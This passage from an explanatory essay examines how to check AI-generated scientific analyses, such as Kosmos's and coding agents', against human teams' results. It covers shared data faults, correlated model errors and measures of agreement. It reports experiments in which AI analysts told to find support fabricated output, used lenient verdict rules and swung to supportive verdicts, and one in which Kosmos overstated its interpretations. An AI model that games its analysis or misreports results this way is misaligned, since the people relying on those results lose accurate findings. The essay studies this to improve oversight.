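A connectome is a map of neurons and the connections, or synapses, between them. Ben Piazza, Dániel Barabási and colleagues had combined eight connectomes from five species, converted them to a common format and corrected for differences in imaging. Kosmos received tables listing each neuron's length, number of synapses and number of partner neurons, along with the local density of synapses for most of the connectomes.

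The preprint had three main findings. The measures follow lognormal distributions, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. Power laws relate the measures to each other. Both patterns suggest that neurons develop through processes that multiply rather than add. According to the objective given to Kosmos, established network models had produced conflicting results. Kosmos was to look for "universal principles", the distributions of the measures and links between them, and to consider how neurons develop. It still had to discover the lognormal pattern, but the objective pointed it towards all three findings. Someone who had never read the preprint might have asked a quite different question about the same tables.

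This preprint was public before the models' training cutoff, so the developers reran Kosmos with older models. It again found the lognormal distributions and power laws. The models therefore probably did not recall the answer from training, but the rerun does not test whether any hints in the question led Kosmos to it.

The two sides' fitted averages matched less well here, with correlations of 0.77 for synapses and 0.46 for partners. Each correlation leaves out two connectomes for which Kosmos's software gave an impossible negative average, so each rests on at most six points. With six points, unrelated values would produce a correlation of at least 0.46, positive or negative, about 36% of the time.

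Mitchener and colleagues blame the mismatch in estimates on a fitting package with known faults. If the human team had used the same package, the estimates might have matched and nobody would have noticed the problem.

| Steps | Mouse brains | Solar cells | Connectomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample and instrument | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Cleaning and reference data | Shared, including the names of the compounds | Partly shared; Kosmos also had raw readings | Shared |
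| Software and statistics | Partly unknown; both compared group averages | Different models, same measure of each factor's importance | Apparently different fitting methods |
| Question | Set by people who knew the human result | Set by people who knew the human result | Set by people who knew the human result |
| Background theory | Kosmos found published work on nucleotide recycling | Unknown | The question described earlier models as unsuccessful |

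### Why the mouse estimates matched almost perfectly

For each metabolite, both sides calculated roughly the same thing:

change = log₁₀(average level in cooled brains / average level in control brains)

Suppose the average level of a compound is 110 in the controls and 220 in the cooled brains. The ratio is 2, and the change on a log10 scale is 0.30. Two competent analysts with the same table should get nearly the same answer, though their results can differ slightly if one takes logarithms before averaging and the other afterwards.

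An *R*² of 0.998 is therefore good evidence that Kosmos read the right columns, compared the right groups and did not invent these numbers. But the correlation would be just as high if the identification software had misnamed a compound, since both sides would report a change of 0.30 for a molecule they had not measured. It would also be as high if the laboratory had processed all the cooled brains in one faulty batch, or if these 12 mice happened to differ from other mice.

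The correlation does not test the explanation either. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the data contain only each metabolite's level at one moment, which is not enough to establish whether the brain was recycling nucleotides or making new ones. A person and a machine can agree on the level of every metabolite and both be wrong about the process that produced those levels.

The lists of top metabolites matched less closely, with nine of Kosmos's 15 also appearing in the original analysis. Since the estimated changes were almost identical, the two sides probably ranked or selected the metabolites differently. The overlap between the lists is therefore better evidence of their analytic choices than the *R*² is. Nucleotide metabolism was still the main result in both analyses, so that conclusion doesn't seem to depend on exactly how each side selected metabolites.

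### Cancer signatures that came from human DNA

A fault in prepared data can mislead many teams at once. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020), Poore, Kopylova and colleagues searched for microbial DNA in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large collection of genetic data from tumours. They reported that most major types of cancer had a distinctive mixture of microbes, and that most of their programs for telling cancers apart were 95% to 100% accurate. More than a dozen later studies used their data to report further links between microbes and cancer, including links with patients' survival.

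Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, went back to the raw data for three types of cancer and found two serious errors.

One error involved the reference database. Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments. Poore's team set aside the fragments that matched the human genome and compared the rest with nearly 60,000 microbial genomes. But the filtering missed an average of more than a million human fragments per sample, and many of the unfinished bacterial genomes in the database contained stretches of human DNA labeled as bacterial. The human fragments matched these stretches, so the software counted them as bacteria. In bladder cancer, Poore's team had counted an average of 560,000 fragments of *Streptococcus* per sample, while Gihawi and colleagues found 36.

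They confirmed the cause by examining one tumour in detail. When they matched its DNA against *Streptococcus* genomes alone, they got 1.4 million hits, about 98% of which were human. Adding the human genome to the database reduced the count to about 11,000.

The other error arose during normalisation, which was supposed to remove technical differences between batches. One of the most useful microbes for identifying a type of adrenal cancer was a virus that infects shrimps. Only one of the 17,625 samples contained any of it, and that sample was not from an adrenal cancer. Yet after normalisation, 90% of the adrenal cancer samples had the same unusual value for the virus, which made them easy to pick out.

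To test how far this problem went, Gihawi and colleagues selected 66 microbes and 12,803 tumours for which every raw count was zero. They ran Poore's original code on the normalised values. The typical program still recognised 94% of the tumours of its own cancer type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. All of this accuracy came from the normalisation, because the raw counts contained no information.

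An AI system and a human team could have worked separately from the normalised table and agreed on both the verdict and the accuracy. Starting again from the raw fragments with a better database, as Gihawi and colleagues did, would have exposed the errors in the table, but changing the learning algorithm would not. Gihawi and colleagues used the same family of matching software as Poore's team, so sharing that tool did not hide the errors here.

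Poore's group defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (2024), using updated methods and citing support from another set of patients. *Nature* retracted the original paper that June. Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024) reports that expert reviewers had considered the authors' response and confirmed that the data no longer supported the affected conclusions. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one of the follow-up studies in *Retraction Note* after they reanalysed their data with an updated pipeline and could not reproduce their results.

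Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024) later extended the reanalysis to 25 types of cancer in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, and reinforced the criticism. However, some tumours do seem to contain microbes. *The new microbiome on the block* (2025) cites decades of experimental evidence for them in at least a limited number of tumour types.

The first clue had been that the programs relied on organisms from places such as the deep sea. Gihawi and colleagues knew that these were unlikely to live in human tumours, information that was not in the dataset. A human team can bring similar outside knowledge to a check if it examines which variables produce a result as well as how accurate the result is.

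### Natural selection on height

In another case, the shared fault was in a set of published estimates. Several teams had reported that natural selection helped make northern Europeans taller than southern Europeans. They used different statistical tests, some comparing populations and others looking for recent genetic changes within one population. However, *Quantitative Human Paleogenetics* points out that most of the teams relied on the same estimates of how each genetic variant affects height, which came from GIANT, a consortium that had combined 79 studies.

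Such estimates can be wrong because of population stratification, in which people in a study have different ancestries and also differ in height for other reasons. Suppose northern Europeans are taller partly because of their diet, and a variant with no effect on height is more common in the north. In a study of people from northern and southern Europe, carriers of the variant will be taller on average, so it will appear to increase height.

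Researchers try to correct for this, and the remaining errors can be tiny for any one variant. But tests for selection combine estimates for many variants. If the errors all follow the same north–south pattern, they add up to what looks like selection for height in the north, and a different test using the same estimates can give the same result.

Two teams reexamined the evidence using UK Biobank, a large genetic study of people in Britain. Berg, Harpak and colleagues found that the signals became much weaker or disappeared (*Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, 2019). Sohail, Maier and colleagues attributed the earlier results to incomplete correction for stratification (*Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, 2019). In a commentary on both papers, Barton, Hermisson and Nordborg urged great care in interpreting claims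 based on this kind of data (*Why structure matters*, 2019).

The effect may still be real, though smaller. Sohail and colleagues found that a weak signal remained within Britain among the variants most strongly linked to height. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (2022) compared siblings, who have the same ancestry, so stratification cannot explain the differences between them. It tested whether variants more strongly linked to height also showed more signs of recent selection for tallness. The correlation was 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.020) with the sibling estimates and 0.022 with ordinary population estimates.

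Comparing the code for the selection tests would have shown differences, because the teams had made different analytic choices. Tracing the data would have shown that both teams used the same table of estimates. Anyone tracing an AI analysis should likewise follow published numbers back to the studies that produced them, particularly if the AI system and the human team both took them from the same well-known paper.

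### Programs that fail on the same inputs

People can make similar mistakes even when they share no data. Engineers once hoped to make critical software safer by asking separate teams to write the same program, running all the versions and accepting the majority's answer. This works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested for this independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

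Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the task with each other, and each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared 241 outputs per input with those of a program that had already passed several million tests.

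Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer on 99% of the inputs. Knight and Leveson predicted how often two or more would fail on the same input by multiplying the individual failure rates, as if the failures were unrelated. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives the prediction as 127 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher. Based on the published failure rates, three or more programs should have failed together on fewer than one of the million inputs, but they did so on 704.

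About half of the faults the researchers found occurred in more than one program. For instance, several students, when testing whether three points lay on a straight line, checked one arrangement of the points and forgot another. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so putting the teams in different places had not prevented them from making the same mistakes.

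Knight and Leveson suggest two explanations that also apply to data analysis. Some parts of a problem may be hard for nearly everyone. Or testing may catch unusual mistakes and miss common ones. If so, careful debugging by both an AI system and a human team would make each more accurate, but they would share a larger proportion of the remaining errors. The experiment used short programs for a single task, so its numbers can't be used as an error rate for scientific analysis.

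Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of the students. They had 23 models write programs in three languages, which produced 69 programs, and 48 of these passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the failures were independent.

Using different languages made little difference. Shape of Code counted the inputs on which two or more programs in the same language failed, and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Since there were only 429 in total, at least 416 must have caused such joint failures in all three languages. Two analyses written in different languages, such as R and Python, could likewise share a misunderstanding. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026)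 therefore separately measures how differently programs are written and whether they fail on the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had used the same specification but thought that none of their common faults came from ambiguity. Either way, checking the specification itself would be useful. A checker can do something similar by asking each side to restate the question in its own words before it begins.

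Partial independence still helped. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, while majority votes among three programs failed on 131. 68% of the possible groups of three never failed.

### Errors that language models share

A human team may ask a chatbot for help, or a developer may use one AI model to check another. Either practice is less useful if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers from hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

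| Set of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, one model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Choosing a model from another company is therefore not enough to make its errors independent.

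Random guessing is a weak comparison because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Some of the "errors" may also be mistakes in the answer key, and good models would agree on those because their shared answer is correct. This could explain part of the pattern among the more accurate models, but probably not all of it.

More recent results suggest that models still make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would be right on about 95% of questions.

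Models also tend to propose similar ideas. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four companies to suggest hypotheses that would extend published papers. By their measure of variety, ten suggestions for materials science papers contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct hypotheses when they came from one model and only 3.6 when they came from ten different models. A second model may therefore be less likely to think of an alternative explanation that the first one missed, although similar ideas are not necessarily wrong.

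None of these studies measures how often a model and a human make the same error. Kim and colleagues compared models with people at matching CVs to jobs, but they treated the human ratings as correct, so any mistake both made would have counted as a right answer. Ron and colleagues gave AI agents the same task that Knight and Leveson had given their students, but compared the agents' failures only with each other. Running the agents' and students' programs on the same inputs would directly measure the overlap in their failures.

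Researchers could run a similar experiment on data analysis by planting known faults in datasets and recording which ones the AI system and the human team each miss. Without such a measurement, a checker has little reason to assume that a human's errors are unrelated to a model's.

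## Deciding what counts as agreement and what to compare it with

After tracing what the two sides share, a checker compares their answers, and the result depends heavily on what counts as a match. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the data and the text of the methods from a published study of immigration and attitudes to the welfare state. Codex tried to reproduce 72 published results and got the same odds ratio, test statistic and significance marker for 1.1% of them. It matched 77.8% when a match required only the same direction and significance marker.

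Alizadeh and colleagues attributed most of the errors they inspected to choices the published study had not mentioned. One was how to treat people whose income appears in the data as 999,996, a code for "no answer". Once Codex had the original code as well, its results matched exactly.

There is no standard measure of agreement. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* attributes the many measures in use to the many questions that researchers ask. In *The reliability of replications*, human teams tried to reproduce numbers from the same immigration study. The organisers expected to need only the numerical distance between the results, but ended up adding two yes-or-no criteria. Researchers need to choose a measure before they see the results. All of these measures can be reasonable, and someone who chooses afterwards can often find one that gives the answer they wanted.

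### What to fix before comparing results

Both sides need to estimate the same quantity, but a hypothesis in ordinary language rarely specifies one. In another experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues asked AI agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The data had two measures of immigration: the share of immigrants in a country's population (the stock) and the change in that share (the flow). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually put both into one statistical model, so each estimate described the effect of one measure with the other held constant. Codex usually tested them separately, and the human teams in the comparison did so in all 342 of their models. Claude Code's estimates could therefore differ from the human ones without either being wrong, because the two sides were estimating different quantities.

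Naming the quantity in advance, as Bertran and colleagues did, avoids this problem. For the football referee data, they chose the difference between dark-skinned and light-skinned players in the probability of a red card, after adjusting for other factors. They let each AI analyst decide how to clean the data, which other variables to use and which model to fit.

If the checker dictates those choices too, the exercise becomes a reproduction. Bertran and colleagues also tried something close to this, giving AI analysts the written specification that one human team had used on the football data and letting them depart from it where they saw good reason. The AI estimates clustered around the human team's, which suggests that the specification left out little that mattered. The clustering is weak evidence that other reasonable analyses would give the same answer, because the AI analysts started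 from the human team's choices.

The hypothesis also needs to state the direction of the effect. A claim that a gene "affects" the response to radiation is correct whichever way the effect goes, which makes it twice as easy to match. Even with a stated direction, the AI analyst's conclusion about whether the data supported the hypothesis contradicted the direction of its own estimate in fewer than 1% of Bertran and colleagues' runs. An AI auditor missed some of these errors, and comparing the signs corrected them.

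When comparing effect sizes, the checker has to decide how close two estimates must be to count as agreeing. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* measured effects in Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. With a tolerance of 0.05 either way, 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original study. With a tolerance of 0.2, 57% did. But the wider tolerance is very lenient for small effects, because if the original effect was 0.2, a reanalysis that found no effect would count as a match.

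A better tolerance is based on what people will do with the result. Suppose a laboratory will follow up a gene only if its correlation with the response is above 0.5. Estimates of 0.70 and 0.62 would then lead to the same decision, but estimates of 0.70 and 0.45 would not.

Overlapping confidence intervals are a weak test of whether two analyses of the same data agree. A confidence interval mainly accounts for sampling error, which is the same for both analyses because they use the same sample. Less precise estimates also pass the test more easily because their intervals are wider. In the football study, which Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) report in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, one team's interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.11 to 78.66 and overlapped with the intervals of all 28 other teams.

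The last thing to fix is the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. Suppose both sides test a hypothesis on six outcomes and get identical results, with all six estimates in the predicted direction and two statistically significant. Alizadeh and colleagues' AI agents used versions of all three rules in this table.

| Rule for "supported" | Verdict on these results | How often a hypothesis with no effect would pass |
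|---|---|---|
| At least four of the six are significant in the predicted direction | Not supported | Less than 1 in 100,000 |
| At least one of the six is significant in the predicted direction | Supported | 14% |
| At least five of the six point in the predicted direction | Supported | 11% |

The last column assumes that the six outcomes are unrelated and that each has a 2.5% chance of a false positive in the predicted direction. Real outcomes often rise and fall together, as attitudes to pensions and health care probably do. This makes the third rule much weaker. If the outcomes always moved together, half of all hypotheses with no effect would pass it.

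Two sides can therefore report opposite verdicts from the same estimates, or the same verdict from quite different estimates. If both used the same lenient rule, their agreement also has a lower likelihood ratio, because false hypotheses pass more often.

### Why a vague hypothesis is easy to match

The immigration question comes from *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), in which 73 teams were asked to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The survey covered six policies, including pensions, health care and help for the unemployed. Testing each policy against two measures of immigration gives 12 obvious tests. If immigration had no effect on support for any of the policies and the tests were unrelated, at least one test would still be significant in the predicted direction about 26% of the time.

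A human team might find that immigration reduces support for public housing, while an AI system finds that it reduces support for pensions. Both could conclude that the hypothesis is supported without agreeing on any estimate.

The same vagueness also makes the estimates vary more. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that Breznau and colleagues tested several hypotheses, so the variation in their results is unsurprising. He adds that most of their estimates lie in a narrow range around zero, much like those of the published study that prompted the question. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agree that researchers should specify hypotheses carefully, but defend the design as realistic because social scientists often start with a given hypothesis and some data that look suitable for testing it.

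Both points seem right, and people who check AI systems are in the position Breznau and Rinke describe. An AI system's hypothesis is a sentence, and someone has to turn it into a quantity. The football study had the same difficulty, although its question looks much clearer. According to *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a many-analyst study in epidemiology, sociologists who reanalysed the football project found four different readings of its question and blamed the unclear wording for the spread of results.

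Some claims are hard to reduce to a number, such as Kosmos's conclusion that cooling mainly changed nucleotide metabolism in the mouse brains. For these, a checker can measure how often a judge sees agreement between conclusions about different questions. The checker gives the judge pairs of conclusions, one from the AI system and one from a human team, without revealing which pairs are about the same question. If the judge finds agreement in 90% of the pairs about the same question but also in 60% of the mismatched pairs, much of the apparent agreement comes from loose wording. The conclusions in the mismatched pairs should come from the same field, because a judge can easily see that a claim about mouse brains doesn't match one about solar cells.

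### Agreement by chance

An AI system and a human team can agree often even if neither learns anything from the data. If each calls 80% of hypotheses supported, whatever the truth, they will both say "supported" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of hypotheses and "not supported" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they will agree on 68%.

Cohen's kappa is a common way to correct for this. It measures how far the observed agreement has moved from the chance level towards perfect agreement:

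kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the two sides agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. If the two sides in the example agree on 75% of hypotheses, kappa is (0.75 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.22. If each side instead supported half the hypotheses, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 75% would give a kappa of 0.5.

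| Hypotheses that each side supports | Agreement by chance | Kappa if they agree on 75% | Agreement needed for a kappa of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 80% |
| 70% | 58% | 0.40 | 83% |
| 80% | 68% | 0.22 | 87% |
| 85% | 75% | 0.02 | 90% |

These percentages are also unreliable when there are few hypotheses. If the two sides in the example compare verdicts on 20 hypotheses, 75% agreement means 15 matches. They would get 15 or more matches about a third of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated.

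Kappa is uninformative if the human team checks only hypotheses that the AI supported, as happens in many checks. The AI's verdict is then always "supported", so observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the human team's rate of support, and kappa is zero however good the two sides are. To get a useful figure, the checker needs to include some hypotheses that the AI tested and rejected, without telling the human team which ones they are.

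Kappa also doesn't correct for shared errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 were true, each side supported 260. If their errors are independent, the two sides agree on 68% of all the hypotheses, and kappa is 0.17. The 15% shared error raises agreement to 88% and kappa to 0.70. A high kappa is evidence that something connects the two sets of verdicts, but that could be the truth, a faulty file or a leak.

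### How often human teams agree with each other

Human teams analyzing the same data can reach different results, so it would be unfair to expect an AI system to match a human team every time. Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams a dataset with 146,028 pairs of players and referees. The teams estimated how much more likely a player with very dark skin was to receive a red card than one with very light skin. Their odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a significant effect in the predicted direction, and nine found no significant effect.

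These figures give the chance that two teams drawn at random agree. Of the 406 possible pairs, both teams found a significant effect in 190 and neither did in 36, so two teams agree on significance about 56% of the time (226/406). They agree on direction 87% of the time, since 27 of the 29 odds ratios were above 1. They agree less often on effect size, with only 34% of pairs having odds ratios within 0.1 of each other.

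The 87% should be interpreted with some caution, because teams analyzing the same dataset can easily agree on direction if the data happen to favor one by chance.

Silberzahn and colleagues found that neither teams' statistical expertise nor the ratings they gave each other's methods explained much of the variation in results. However, *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* cites a later analysis in which teams with higher ratings got more similar results. Some of the variation came from adjusting for a player's club and league. The dataset recorded these only as they were at the time of collection, although the red cards came from whole careers. One team leader noticed that several teams with non-significant results had made this adjustment. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these variables to rerun their models without them, and let each team decide which version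 to keep.

By the end, 78% of the analysts agreed that the effect was positive and that its cause was unknown. They were much less willing to endorse referee bias as the explanation so, as with the mouse brains, agreement on the numbers did not establish the mechanism.

Breznau and colleagues found even less agreement on verdicts. Some teams gave separate conclusions for the two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it and 12 said the data could not test it. Two conclusions drawn at random match about 45% of the time.

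The organisers catalogued 107 common features of the analyses and the teams, but these explained less than 5% of the variation in the numerical results. The teams also drew different conclusions from similar numbers. The share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

*Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reports a finance project in which 164 teams tested six hypotheses on 17 years of trading in a European stock-index future. Gao and Xiao later imitated the project with AI agents. For a question about market efficiency, the middle half of the teams' estimates spanned 6.7 percentage points a year. Judging by the typical standard error, sampling error alone would have produced a span of about 3.4 points. The confidence interval from any one analysis therefore left out most of the uncertainty. Peer feedback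 brought the estimates closer together.

The number of teams with a significant result ranged from 6 out of 164 for one hypothesis to 125 for another. Two random teams would agree on significance 93% of the time in the first case and 64% in the second. The 93% is high mostly because hardly any teams found a significant effect.

| Study | What two random teams or conclusions agree on | How often |
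|---|---|---|
| Silberzahn and colleagues | Direction | 87% |
| Silberzahn and colleagues | Whether the effect is significant | 56% |
| Silberzahn and colleagues | Odds ratio within 0.1 | 34% |
| Breznau and colleagues | Supported, rejected or not testable | 45% |
| Menkveld and colleagues, hypothesis with most significant results | Whether the effect is significant | 64% |
| Menkveld and colleagues, hypothesis with fewest | Whether the effect is significant | 93% |

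These rates depend on the question, the data and how clear the effect is, so none of them is a universal standard. The only direct way to find the human baseline for a new dataset is to have more than one human team analyse it.

### How instructions change an AI analyst's verdict

AI analysts make it possible to measure how far the same analyst's conclusion depends on what someone asked for, which is difficult to study in people. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses with four language models, using the football data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers and a long-running survey of American voters. Each AI analyst had one of five sets of instructions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false and one described it as probably true. The other two told the analyst to search for supportive results, and the stronger one also told it not to mention the nature of the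 exercise in its report.

Some pilot runs had produced recalled or invented results, so the researchers had another AI model audit the full transcript of every run. It rejected about a third for faults such as invented output, the wrong quantity or no measure of uncertainty, leaving 3,303 runs. It rejected 23% of runs with neutral instructions and 57% of those with the strongest instructions to find support.

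Rejection rates also varied between models, from 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 48% for Qwen3 Coder. Sonnet 4.5 may have been the most careful analyst, but it was also the auditor and may have overlooked its own kinds of mistake. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may need fewer exclusions.

The instructions had a large effect on the verdicts. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was higher under the strongest instructions to find support than under the sceptical instructions, by 34 percentage points in the voter survey and 66 points in the programming trial. Auditing narrowed the gap but did not close it. Describing the hypothesis as likely or unlikely made a modest difference. A request to keep looking for evidence could therefore do much more harm than an ordinary prompt from a hopeful scientist, which may do little.

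### Comparing AI agents with human teams on the same question

Alizadeh and colleagues made the closest comparison so far between AI and human analysts on one dataset. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on Breznau and colleagues' immigration data and compared the results with those of 20 of the 73 human teams. Claude Code fitted 1,058 models in total, Codex 359, and the human teams 342. In all three groups, most estimates had confidence intervals that included zero.

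The estimates were broadly similar. Across attitudes to jobs, unemployment, income differences and old age, only Codex's estimates on old age differed significantly from the human ones. On housing and health, Claude Code's estimates varied less than the humans'. Both agents differed from the human teams in the same direction on the composite scale, which combines answers about several policies into one score. Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that the agents built the scale from a more uniform set of questions, while the human teams followed a variety of theories.

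The composite scale departed from human practice, but this would have gone unnoticed if a second AI system had been the checker, because the two systems would have resembled each other. More generally, the two agents' analytic choices were closer to each other's than to the human teams'.

The match on the other outcomes is less secure than it looks. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the share of each group's estimates that fell below any given value and measured the largest gap. For Claude Code, a gap of 22 percentage points on jobs was not significant, but a gap of 21 points on housing was. Finding no significant difference does not establish that two sets of estimates are close, so a tolerance fixed in advance would have been more informative. The agents may also have seen the human results, which had been public since 2022, because they could search the web.

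The verdicts were much less stable than the estimates. With neutral instructions, Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs. When the researchers told it to explore defensible analyses and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, this rose to 18 of 20. The average share of its estimates that were significant in the predicted direction rose only from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be chance. Codex's supportive verdicts rose only from 3 to 5.

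This could greatly change a reported agreement rate. Of Breznau and colleagues' 89 conclusions, 26% supported the hypothesis. If "rejected" and "not testable" both count as "not supported", a randomly chosen verdict from Claude Code under neutral instructions would match a randomly chosen human conclusion about 69% of the time. Under the instruction to select favourable results, it would match only 31% of the time, although the estimates had barely moved. If most human teams had supported the hypothesis, the same instruction would have made the AI look far more accurate.

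The human baseline also depends on who classifies the teams. Alizadeh and colleagues classify 8 of 72 human teams, or 11%, as supporting the hypothesis. Claude Code's 10% under neutral instructions looks typical of human teams by that count, but cautious compared with the 26% figure.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to missing rules. Under neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule for reaching a verdict, compared with 8 of 20 under the instruction to select. At least 10 of the 12 plans without a rule in the latter group led to a supportive verdict. But 18 of that group's 20 runs were supportive, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have been supportive too. Under neutral instructions, none of the runs with a rule was supportive. Having a rule therefore gave little protection when the agent wrote it under pressure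 to find support. One run chose a rule that counted how many estimates pointed in the predicted direction, which its results easily passed.

The checker should write the verdict rule, or the two sides should agree on it, before either sees any results. A short program can then apply it to both sets of estimates. Neither side's prose summary should count as its verdict.

### What level of agreement to demand

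For most purposes, the main criterion should be agreement on the estimate. Both sides should estimate the same named quantity, find the same direction and come within a tolerance the checker set beforehand. Agreement on direction alone may be enough to choose which of many hypotheses to test next in the laboratory, where a wrong choice wastes only one experiment. Agreement on the verdict adds nothing if the verdict follows from matching estimates by a fixed rule. Without such a rule, agreement on the verdict may reflect how each side chose to describe its results.

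Even a close match between one AI run and one human team is weak evidence that the AI analyses data well. In the football study, an AI system that reported a significant effect whatever the data would match 20 of the 29 human teams, or 69%. A system as good as a typical human team would match only 56% of the other teams. A single match on significance is therefore only about 0.8 times as likely from the good system as from the one that ignores the data.

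One disagreement with a human analysis does not show that the AI made a mistake, because two good human teams disagreed on significance 44% of the time.

Running the AI system repeatedly takes little effort and helps with the comparison. A checker could run it 20 times with neutral instructions, keep every result, and see where the human estimate falls among them. Suppose the 20 runs put the correlation between *CDO1* and the response at 0.62 to 0.74, and a human team gets 0.68. The human estimate closely matches a result that varies little with the AI's choices from run to run. If the runs had ranged from 0.10 to 0.80, 0.68 would still fall inside the range, but so would many very different estimates.

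However, 20 runs of one system will tend to vary less than 20 teams would. Gao and Xiao found that agents try a narrower range of methods than people do, and in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, two models built by Codex typically shared far more analytic choices than two built by people. The spread between runs will therefore tend to understate how much the answer depends on the analysis. Adding a second AI model from another company widens the range somewhat.

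More human teams would help most, and even three would give some idea of how much people differ on the question. If there is money for only one, that team can report every analysis it considers defensible and say which it prefers. The checker can then compare two ranges of results instead of two single results and, if the ranges do not overlap, look for the analytic choice that explains the difference.

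## What human checkers catch and miss

Human teams make errors when they check AI-generated results, though people who compare an AI system's result with a human team's often treat the human result as the correct one. A team can miss a fault in the AI's analysis, reject a sound analysis, or make a mistake of its own. How often it does so depends on the kind of claim it is checking.

### Ratings of 102 statements from Kosmos

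Kosmos's developers took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked expert scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. Rodriques and Hinks describe the raters as independent. However, ten co-authors are credited with "scientific evaluation of Kosmos output", and it is unclear whether they rated these statements.

The raters first read the report without following its links to code and papers. If a statement came from data analysis, they tried to reproduce it with their own code. If it came from the literature, they looked for papers that supported it. If it was an interpretation, they assumed the results behind it were correct and judged only whether the inference was reasonable. The counts below are the ones that fit the published percentages.

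| Kind of statement | Rated accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

With only 19 interpretations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. Even so, a gap this large between interpretation and data analysis would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

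Anyone with the data can check a calculation, and the raters caught some plain mistakes by doing so. In the study of cooled mice, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between two substances in the animals kept warm. A rater found only a weak correlation that was not statistically significant, and concluded that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some mice.

Interpretations are harder to check because they go beyond the data. Kosmos measured how much of a common membrane fat contained polyunsaturated fatty acids. The average was 31.0% in the cooled brains and 30.0% in the warm ones, with the controls in between. Kosmos's interpretation was that the brain adapts its membranes to the cold. The rater disagreed because the difference might be too small to matter and other changes in the membrane could cancel it out.

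These numbers could reflect a protective mechanism, a side effect of cooling, or a difference with no consequences. As with nucleotide recycling, a human team that got the same percentages would not have confirmed the explanation. Rodriques and Hinks attribute the low score for interpretation to Kosmos's tendency to confuse statistical significance with scientific value. Evaluators also found that it made claims that were too strong.

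The 57.9% is probably too high, because the raters assumed the underlying results were correct. If an interpretation depends on one data analysis, and errors in the two are unrelated, both will be right about half the time (0.855 × 0.579).

### Errors that produce the expected result

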